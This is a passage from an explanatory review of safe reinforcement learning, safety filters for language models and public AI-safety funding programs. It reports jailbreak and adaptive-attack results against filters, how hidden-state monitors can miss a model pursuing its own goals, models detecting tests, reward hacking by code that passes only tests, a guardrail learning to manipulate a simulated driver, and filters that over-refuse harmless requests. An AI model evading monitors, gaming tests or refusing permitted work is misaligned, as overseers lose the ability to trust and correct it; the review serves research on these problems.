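which is just below one in a billion. There are two problems with this solution. If each detector also raises a false alarm 3% of the time, a robot that stops whenever any of them reports a person will stop needlessly in about 17% of cases (1 − 0.97⁶). More importantly, real detectors do not fail independently. If one scene in 10,000 is so foggy that all six fail together, the combined rate cannot fall below one in 10,000, however many similar detectors the engineers add. The study therefore suggests different kinds of sensor, such as radar and laser scanners, which can work when cameras fail.

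It also suggests that each component should report its own uncertainty. If a car's vision component reports high uncertainty, the car can slow down and take more pictures. The committee recommends handling new situations with an "outer loop" in which the system detects something unfamiliar and engineers collect data, retrain the system and check it again. This is close to the cycle that Matni and Pappas had proposed to NSF.

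A box in the summary of the National Academies study limits safety to physical harm to people or property and places the wider debate on AI safety out of scope. It describes that debate in terms of privacy, security, fairness, economic inequality and ethics, and does not mention the loss of control over advanced AI that concerns many alignment researchers. The committee stressed that the wider issues may still deserve urgent attention. It did not focus on chatbots, but it warned that language models produce made-up facts and answers that users seem to want to hear, and that the models' performance falls short of safety standards.

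The restriction made the task manageable, because engineers can estimate the probability of a collision far more easily than the probability of a harmful goal. It also meant that Open Philanthropy, which was concerned about advanced AI, paid for a study that could help with that problem only indirectly. Methods for measuring uncertainty or detecting unfamiliar inputs may transfer to language models, but the study does not test this.

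The National Academies recommend a national effort on "embodied AI", meaning AI that interacts with the physical world, and explicitly model it on the cyber-physical systems initiative. Such a program could bring together machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, but it would again mainly fund work on robots, vehicles and infrastructure.

### No named successor

The program appears to have ended after its two planned rounds. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page lists it as archived in 2026 and names no later call. The page for another archived call from the same part of the agency, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs, Large Projects*, links to a newer version. The lack of such a link is fairly good evidence that the program has no direct successor, but NSF could still support similar projects under another name.

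The 2023 call had already given the program's lifetime as fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so its end doesn't necessarily mean that NSF judged it a failure. In 2025, Alur and colleagues referred to the "first two iterations" of the call and argued for an AI safety research program that would bring more communities together, so at least some participants wanted the effort to continue. Synergy projects can last up to four years, and the Cornell and Georgia Tech project still has until September 2027 to run its tests with robotic cars and human drivers.

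## Constrained training and safety filters for language models

Beyond NSF's program, researchers have applied constrained RL and safety filters to language models. Constrained training changes the model, while a safety filter corrects the model's output during use without changing the model.

### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people say which of two answers they prefer overall. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses, and the other gives complete, well-organised advice. The second is more helpful and the first is safer, so a person who has to choose must also decide how much each quality matters. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge the two qualities separately. The researchers, all at Peking University, describe their method as the first to combine safe RL with RLHF. It works as follows:

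1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They compare answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. If it scores two answers R₁ and R₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)). A lead of one point means 73%.
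4. They train a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons in the same way. Comparisons show only which answer is worse, so the researchers also use the safety labels, which teach the model to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.
5. The language model answers a set of prompts, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
6. The researchers update the multiplier λ from the average cost, as in the Lagrangian method for robots, and repeat steps 5 and 6.

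Dai and colleagues first required every possible answer to have a cost of at most zero. RL methods cannot easily guarantee this, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost instead. This is a weaker limit than the delivery robot's, because the robot's cost is never negative and safe trips cannot offset unsafe ones. In Safe RLHF, nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 can offset one harmful answer with a cost of 9. Developers can require an average well below zero, but even that does not rule out a very harmful answer.

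The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training data. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, these gains mean that people would find the final model's answer more helpful than the original's about 89% of the time and less harmful about 80% of the time.

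Two comparisons suggest that the method contributed to the gains. A model trained on overall preferences for the same first-round answers became more helpful, but improved much less in harmlessness. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights for the cost, from 0.01 to 100, but the extreme weights sacrificed one quality for the other, and the moderate ones did not match the adjustable multiplier. However, the starting model was easy to improve on, since more than half of its answers to these prompts were harmful.

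The cost model is also unreliable. It classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 86% in the third. The multiplier responds to this model's scores, not to actual harm. Dai and colleagues trained only on single exchanges, which leaves out harm that develops over a conversation.

### Successors to Safe RLHF

Later researchers have tried to fix the oscillation caused by a changing penalty. The delivery robot's penalty updates gave the right policy only on average over many rounds, and the robot might always go fast in the last round. This is a problem for a developer, who releases only the final model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the final model provably converges.

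*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. Dai and colleagues' results don't count against this, because they penalised all cost, and a penalty can also apply only to cost above the limit. If the robot loses 10 points for each unit of average cost above 0.2 and nothing below that, its best policy is to go fast exactly 20% of the time. Any penalty above 6 gives the same result, so the exact value doesn't have to be found by trial and error.

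Other successors change the constraint or when it applies. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with a chosen high probability, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model frozen and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original training loop to models that accept images.

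Some of these experiments are very small by current standards. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on a model with 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B, using one consumer graphics card. The scores come from the Peking group's published reward and cost models, so the cost model's mistakes affect the results. An experiment like this can show that an algorithm works as intended, but not whether it would make a current commercial model safer.

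### A conversation as a game

Constrained training scores an answer as soon as the model has written it, but Bajcsy and Fisac argue that the harm often depends on what the user does next. They model a conversation as a game like the one in reachability analysis, where a pilot plays against the worst possible wind. The AI system chooses what to say, and an imaginary opponent tries to cause harm by choosing the user's response from the actions the user could plausibly take. The system's internal representation of the conversation replaces the position and speed of an aircraft.

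The filter has three parts. A fallback policy is designed only to avoid harm, a monitor predicts whether the fallback could still do so after a proposed sentence, and an intervention rule replaces the sentence if the monitor predicts it could not. Designers also have to define harm, and Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for that definition: rules set by society, common sense, direct feedback from the user, and needs the system infers from the user's behaviour. They cite Safe RLHF's harmfulness labels as an example of direct feedback.

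In one example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child whose parents are out asks a chatbot for help making popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to put the kernels in a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it for about four minutes. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the user could have been harmed, it answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate. They call this anecdotal evidence that language models can recognise common-sense hazards, but a safety filter would have to recognise them before the child acts.

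Suppose the kitchen has one metal bowl and one glass bowl, and the chatbot is about to say "take a bowl". What the filter should do depends on its assumptions about the child.

| What the child might do | What the filter does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for each instruction | Leaves the sentence unchanged | The chatbot can still ask what the bowl is made of before it mentions the microwave |
| Go ahead without waiting | Changes it to "take a microwave-safe bowl" | The child could microwave the metal bowl before reading the next message |
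| Go ahead, and not know which bowls are safe | Suggests a snack that needs no microwave | Neither sentence prevents the harm |

Bajcsy and Fisac's solution of specifying a microwave-safe bowl from the start fits the second row. The third row shows how a filter becomes too cautious. If it assumes that users may misunderstand anything, it can hardly recommend cooking.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor predicts correctly and the user stays within the assumed range of behaviour, the system never enters a state that it classifies as a failure, whatever the main model proposes. The guarantee covers only failures that the system recognises, so if the chatbot has not learned that metal is dangerous in a microwave, the child can start a fire without contradicting the theorem. They acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect some harms, such as the psychological effect of a racist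 remark.

### ReGuard, a filter for agents

Bajcsy, Fisac and others later built ReGuard, a filter for language-model agents (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025, *From Refusal to Recovery*). It detects danger and chooses a safer action. They used a version of the reachability formula to train a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to predict how close an agent would come to failure if it did its best to avoid failure from then on.

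In the main test, a model received a written description of a simulated road and had to steer a vehicle past obstacles. The table shows each system's results.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the vehicle's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
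| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 22.8% | 76.8% |

ReGuard had learned from simulated crashes in this task, while the last three models had no special training for it. GPT-5 also had little chance to reason, so its result is weak evidence of what later models could do. Still, the comparison shows that a very small model can learn to look several steps ahead if it trains on the consequences of actions.

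ReGuard's monitor correctly approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback could recover. However, it also approved 44% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover, because it overestimated the fallback's ability to prevent failure.

Many existing guardrails refuse to continue when they detect danger. The researchers retrained one of these, Llama Guard, for the driving task. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. It did not help more vehicles reach the goal, and a real car at high speed still has to do something after its software refuses to act.

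The other tests gave mixed results. In a simulated shop, ReGuard kept the basket under a $50 budget in seven of eight cases, but GPT-4o did the same without special training. In another driving test, the guardrail advised a language model that simulated a driver. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one that ignored advice unless it sounded urgent. The researchers had given the guardrail the correct steering action, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver rather than how well it could choose an action. With the second driver, it learned to emphasise the danger and write the action in capitals. Bajcsy and Fisac had warned in 2024 that people could misuse systems that predict users' reactions to manipulate those users.

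### Filters inside the model

Other filters act on a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) before it chooses the next one. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) trained a neural network to predict from these numbers whether an answer would become offensive. If the predicted safety margin is too small, their method, BRT-Align, tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one with the largest predicted margin.

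They tested it on five open models and compared it with two earlier methods that also treat text generation as a system to control. SaP keeps the hidden state inside a region with flat sides, and RE-Control adjusts that state to increase a learned safety score. The table shows how often each method produced an inoffensive answer, counting only prompts that led to offensive answers without a filter.

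| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 73.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 69.4% |
| Falcon 7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 67.4% |

BRT-Align still left between 15% and 46% of these answers offensive. A single classifier, trained on tweets, supplied the training signal and scored the results, so the filter may partly have learned to produce text that the classifier scores well. Some corrected answers were inoffensive but made little sense, such as one that asked readers how they would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

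False alarms are another problem. On Llama 2, the monitor caught 98% of offensive answers but also flagged 25% of the inoffensive ones. On one test set, about 14% of that model's answers were offensive, and at that rate six in ten alarms would be false.

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier functions, as in the example of the braking car. It trains neural networks to give safe hidden states positive values and unsafe ones negative values. When the value is too low, a formula calculates the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on the smallest model, compared with at least 140 for SaP.

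The barriers were trained on 320 harmful requests, using nine kinds of jailbreak attack, and tested on 80 others. The evaluation also included an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the particular defence in use. The table shows how often the attacks produced harmful answers.

| Model | Nine standard attacks, no filter | Nine standard attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
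|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The standard test used new requests but the same nine kinds of attack that the barriers had been trained on. The adaptive results are therefore better evidence of how the filter would perform against a determined attacker. They range from excellent for Llama 2 to poor for Gemma 2, where the rate also varied widely between training runs.

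The filter had little effect on most measures of general ability, but Qwen2's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13%. A much stronger setting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2 to 2.7%, but it also made the model refuse 77% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 28% without a filter.

### What remains of the guarantee

The optimisation methods transfer to language models with few changes. Safe RLHF uses the same multiplier as constrained RL for robots, ReGuard learns from the reachability formula, and BarrierSteer applies the same condition as the filter on the braking car. The guarantees also depend on three things that engineers can measure or derive for the car but have to learn from data for a language model.

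| Ingredient | Braking car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Contact with the obstacle | A score from a classifier trained on labelled answers |
| State | Distance and speed | Hidden states, or a written description of the situation |
| Dynamics | The physics of braking | An approximation, or predictions learned from sample answers |

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, assuming the learned barrier is correct and the filter can push the hidden state in any direction. In BarrierSteer's default setting, an unsafe state has to recover only about 1% of its shortfall with each token, so recovering half could take about 69 tokens. The low attack rates are therefore an experimental result and do not follow from the theorem. Tran and colleagues say their guarantee applies to hidden states, not to the worst text the model might write.

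Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, account for one of these errors, the slight difference there may be between a toxicity classifier and the smooth copy of it that their filter needs. The filter keeps the copy's toxicity score a set distance below the limit. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.05 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.2, the original classifier's score is still at least 0.15 below the limit. The proof treats the model's layers as a continuous flow and leaves out the random choice of words. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this idealised model and the score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model.

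Other guarantees do not require a model of the dynamics. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask which kinds of output a user can obtain from a model at all. They sort outputs into N groups and calculate how many random trials are enough to observe, with confidence 1 − δ, every group that has a probability of at least p:

number of trials ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p), and at least N

With ten groups, 95% confidence and a p of 5%, 104 trials are enough for any model, whatever its internal workings. An output that occurs once in a million trials would require about 5.3 million, so the method suits common behaviour better than rare disasters. Cheng and colleagues also found that models often could not be steered to every desired output, even in simple tasks. A filter may therefore have no safe alternative to which it can reliably steer the model.

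Learned components also weaken safety guarantees for robots. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes robot safety filters that use a learned model of the world. Both their definition of failure and their prediction of it come from training. But developers can check a robot's predictions against physical collisions, while people may disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful.

Bajcsy and Fisac expect the assurances to get stronger as AI models improve, because a better model of people and the world also makes a better filter. They suggest statistical methods for estimating how often the learned parts are wrong. They also point out that the filter needs only the set of possible user responses, not the probability of each. Their argument resembles Perrier's, that approximate models can still give useful bounds.

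This reply is convincing for ordinary accidents such as the metal bowl, since a more capable model will have learned more about kitchens. It is weaker for attackers, who can also use better models. It is also weaker for a model that pursues its own goals, because a filter that reads the model's hidden states works only if those states reveal the harm. Bajcsy and Fisac say a filter could help detect such misalignment if no unauthorised party can remove or alter it. They concede that assurances will probably remain statistical for the foreseeable future, and that even a very reliable system could fail in a rare, catastrophic way.

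### Funders and companies

Some of this work had the same funders as research on robots. NSF supported ReGuard through a graduate fellowship and two other awards. Karnik and Bansal, both at Stanford, had funding for their work on language models from outside the joint program, through Open Philanthropy, an NSF CAREER award and Stanford itself. Bansal, a control engineer, had earlier co-written the tutorial on reachability.

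Companies have taken part in some of the research and use related techniques. Apple researchers co-wrote *GenCtrl* with academics. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of training that balances separate goals with hand-set weights, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts the weights automatically. Tran and colleagues built on earlier classifiers that detect unsafe behaviour in frontier models from their hidden states and have shown promising results in production-grade settings. Those classifiers do not steer the model towards safe answers, and Tran and colleagues leave the use of BarrierSteer on frontier models to future work.

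## Guaranteed safe AI and new public money for alignment

A safety filter for a language model relies on learned models of harm, state and dynamics, and nobody can easily tell where they are wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), written by seventeen researchers from alignment, formal methods and machine learning, proposes that developers express harm, state and dynamics as far as possible in mathematics that people can inspect. The paper calls this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". David Dalrymple already worked for a British public agency, which has backed a program along these lines with £59 million.

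### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee rests on three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover every possible effect that matters to the safety specification, and should include too many possibilities rather than too few.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate. Ideally, people would set this level by deliberating together.
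3. A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or a limit on the probability that it fails. Other people must be able to check the result.

For the delivery robot, the world model would describe braking, pavements and how pedestrians move. The specification might allow at most one collision in ten million trips, and the verifier would have to prove that, according to the model, the robot's policy stays within this limit. Without a world model, an engineer could only prove facts about inputs and outputs, such as that the robot brakes whenever its camera reports a person. This would not prove that nobody gets hurt. As in the Simplex architecture, the policy can be a neural network that nobody understands.

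Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. A robot rewarded for delivering faster can always earn more, so training keeps pushing it towards any loophole. A limit on collisions stops creating that pressure once the robot meets it.

They rank versions of each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table gives three levels for each.

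| Component | Weak | Stronger | Most ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1) | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked (level 3) | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world (level 5) |
| Safety specification | People judge the system by intuition (level 1) | Handwritten formal rules for a limited property, such as collisions (level 3) | Everything people might want in every context (level 7) |
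| Verifier | Engineers run whatever tests occur to them (level 1) | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure (level 9) | A proof short enough for people to read and check (level 10) |

The top level for world models suits properties that depend only on software, such as whether a program sorts addresses correctly. It doesn't suit a robot's safety, which always depends on its surroundings.

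*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has authors from several fields. Stuart Russell had co-written *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett work on formal verification, and Alessandro Abate applies verification to control systems. Ben Goldhaber and Nora Ammann came from non-profits that work on alignment, and Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning. The paper is a position paper without experiments, so its authors could agree on a goal without combining their methods in a working system.

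### Objections and the authors' replies

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the robot is safe for n steps if the model is right. The robot is then safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

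With 1,000 steps per trip and an ε of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of a trip without a collision is only about 90%. To guarantee at most one collision in ten million trips, ε would have to be about one in ten billion. The formula is cautious because it counts every error in the model as a collision, but it requires a trustworthy value of ε, and engineers would have great difficulty measuring an error rate that low. The errors also may not be random, since a capable AI system with harmful goals could look for situations in which the model is wrong.

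Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model could be in a form that people cannot read or check, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret.

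They suggest that the model list things a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check all of them. Reachability analysis treats wind and other aircraft in much the same way, and both approaches make robots too cautious around people.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write them down, but it does not show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to rely on.

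The second objection is that harm is hard to specify. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice requires a very detailed model of what users will do with the advice, while a rule against advice it *believes* to be harmful requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could use a measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimises for the substitute may find ways to satisfy it while still doing harm. Learning the specification from people's choices is also difficult, because many different goals can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

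In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule for a whole system can be simpler than rules for its parts. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what a car's vision network should recognise as a pedestrian, but "the car must not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise. They also expect AI to help, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. They list narrow tasks that need no general definition of harm, such as building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

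The narrow tasks are the most convincing part of this reply, although they avoid unstated goals without specifying them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should aim for. That is true, but a mistake in the formal goal may do more damage when people trust the system because of a proof.

A third objection is that a proof covers the model and not the world. Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending verification down to chips and sensors, and building larger systems from parts that each have a proof. Their example self-driving car also has a backup system and monitors that check the model's assumptions. But Alur and colleagues note that a monitor usually has no independent record of the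 truth while the system is running. If a car's camera misses a pedestrian, the car may have no other way to detect that person.

Proofs also take a lot of expert work. Alur and colleagues write that formal verification has serious difficulty with large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an answer is misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the work on proofs. They proposed training a system that interacts only with a proof checker and knows little about the outside world. People would not need to understand its proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm each step is valid.

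This expectation about AI has held up well, and it soon changed the British program. But even when an AI system can write proofs easily, somebody still has to state what it should prove.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, started its Safeguarded AI program in mid-2024 and plans to end it in late 2027. The original idea was a "gatekeeper", a system that would let AI act in a setting such as a power grid only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for the program's next phase, that ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

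The first part of the program develops tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to define languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. One aim is to describe software, physical motion and chance events in a single framework. NSF had complained in 2008 that engineers lacked a way to combine descriptions of software and physical motion. Most of the projects come from logic, the theory of programming languages and category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together.

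A few of the theory grants are closer to control or alignment. Abate leads a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates, which resemble Lyapunov functions but apply to systems with random behaviour. They assign a number to each state, and that number only has to fall on average. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, leads a project called Learning-Theoretic AI Safety.

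For the second part, ARIA planned a competition to award £18 million to a non-profit that would train AI to use the tools, but cancelled it shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

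The third part covered applications, and nine teams began work in April 2025 on methods for safety-critical uses, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase for physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish. It chose cybersecurity instead because it saw a more urgent need there. Ammann, who had become program director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

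ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5–3.5 million for teams that build secure systems and £2–3 million for a team that tries to break into them. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, previously led a DARPA program that showed the value of formally verified software against attackers.

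The change of direction makes useful results more likely, because researchers can define correct behaviour far more exactly for a program than for a city street. It also moves money away from research on robots and on what an AI system is trying to do. The project on containing agents is closest to the original aim.

Dalrymple also sees a use for the tools in training AI. A model rewarded for passing tests can write code that works only on those tests. A proof is harder to cheat because it has to cover every case, but if the specification is wrong, a model could earn the reward with a valid proof of something nobody needed.

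So far, the program has mostly produced foundational work and prototypes rather than evidence of safer systems. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed over 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products.

### The Alignment Project

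The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched an alignment fund in July 2025 with an initial sum of over £15 million. This was more than Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts at roughly $12 million.

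The fund also draws on private money, so companies that develop advanced AI are helping to pay for independent research on its dangers. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft support it, as do charities, ARIA, and Canadian and Australian public bodies. The total had reached £27 million by the first awards in early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

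UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions about how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and how to stop systems that do. A safe-RL researcher might be able to help with the second, since a safety filter is supposed to work whatever action the main controller proposes. The institute organised its list of problems by academic discipline, and its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* calls for researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before."

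The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

The winners come from fields such as mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and how a system's memory affects its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method designed to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is developing a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system (Stanford MS&E, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*). Three researchers in Germany have two years of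 funding for five full-time staff to study whether models can detect when they are being tested, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026).

The fund also supports work that grew directly out of guaranteed safe AI. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Their exchange is much easier to read than a formal proof, but it provides a weaker guarantee because a persuasive argument in words can still be wrong.

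The grants are too recent for major results. UK AISI initially planned another round for summer 2026. Its later notice, *The Alignment Project*, described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. For a professor deciding whether to train doctoral students in a new subject, a fund without a fixed schedule is less useful than a program like NSF's on cyber-physical systems, which ran for many years.

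### Canada and Europe

Canada's AI Safety Institute funds research through CIFAR, a government-supported research organisation. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the program is worth C$27 million and would initially focus on current and emerging risks rather than threats to humanity's survival. The table shows how its grants have developed.

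| Announced | Awards | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten projects, C$100,000 each | Misinformation, privacy, autonomous systems, alignment with human values and others |
| November 2025 | Two networks, C$700,000 each | Bias against dialects; AI-generated evidence in court |
| February 2026 | Four projects, C$165,000 each for a year | Alignment, as part of the British-led fund |
| March 2026 | Eight projects, over C$1 million in total | AI safety in the social sciences and humanities |

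The 2025 awards add up to C$2.4 million, the total given for the year in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Only some of this money went to alignment, but the four grants from February 2026 are all for alignment (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

Two of the four projects address problems familiar to control engineers. Zhijing Jin of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together. Bei Jiang of Alberta is adapting statistical methods for rare events to language models, whose worst failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The other two are a statistical study of whether further training can reliably correct a misaligned model and a simulated physics dataset for studying how models learn.

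In continental Europe, broader public research programs also fund these subjects. The Hybrid Intelligence Center, a ten-year program of the Dutch education ministry, partly funded *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). The paper studies how safety training affects misaligned behaviour during later reinforcement learning.

The European Union supported *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Bettina Könighofer, Stefan Pranger and others, through two grants. One is for verification and controller design. The other, RobustifAI, is for making generative AI more robust by combining neural networks with symbolic methods, though it also supported this work on safe RL.

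### AI Forge in the United States

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attacks, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA (2026) drew up research challenges for the program after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies. The agencies announced the program, called AI Forge, in June.

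Universities will lead the projects, and a non-profit will administer them. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, but the figure comes from a vendor's blog, not the agencies. DARPA and NSF asked universities to describe what they could contribute before inviting proposals, and DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses. The program is evidence of what the government wants to fund, but it does not yet show who will do the research.

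All three subjects matter to alignment researchers, and the request for information also appeared on the forum LessWrong, but the goals are mainly military. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* defines the aim of AI control as "ensuring reliable performance". Alignment researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. A control engineer could easily propose a project under DARPA's definition without considering a model that works against its users.

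Attacks are one of AI Forge's main subjects, whereas NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program excluded research on adversaries. AI Forge also involved AI companies from the start, and they could give university groups access to models, which a grant alone does not provide.

### Who has moved between the fields

The new public money mostly funds alignment and the methods of safe RL side by side. ARIA brought formal-methods researchers and a few alignment researchers into one program, but most of its theory grants went to mathematicians and computer scientists outside both communities. The Alignment Project has attracted economists, physicists and statisticians to alignment. Ten of its projects that funders and universities have described, including the four in Canada, do not propose constrained RL or a safety filter. These ten are not a random sample, so others may.

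One exception is Radu Calinescu of York, who leads one of ARIA's theory projects on modelling and verification. He has co-written work on shields for reinforcement learning, which *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) cites. His case shows that ARIA's call could attract someone from safe RL, but his project continues earlier work on verification and does not have to address misaligned goals.

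The methods of safe reinforcement learning have spread more widely than its researchers have. Ammann lists control barrier functions and Lyapunov functions among the certificates that ARIA's tools should be able to store and check. Researchers who have never worked on a robot may therefore use these functions to verify software written by AI.

Scott Niekum, who co-wrote the original shielding paper with Könighofer and others, has moved more clearly towards alignment. NSF supported Niekum's part in that paper in 2017 and now supports Niekum's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, as does Open Philanthropy. The laboratory's paper *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies a method from constrained RL to language models. None of the new government alignment programs appears among the laboratory's funders.
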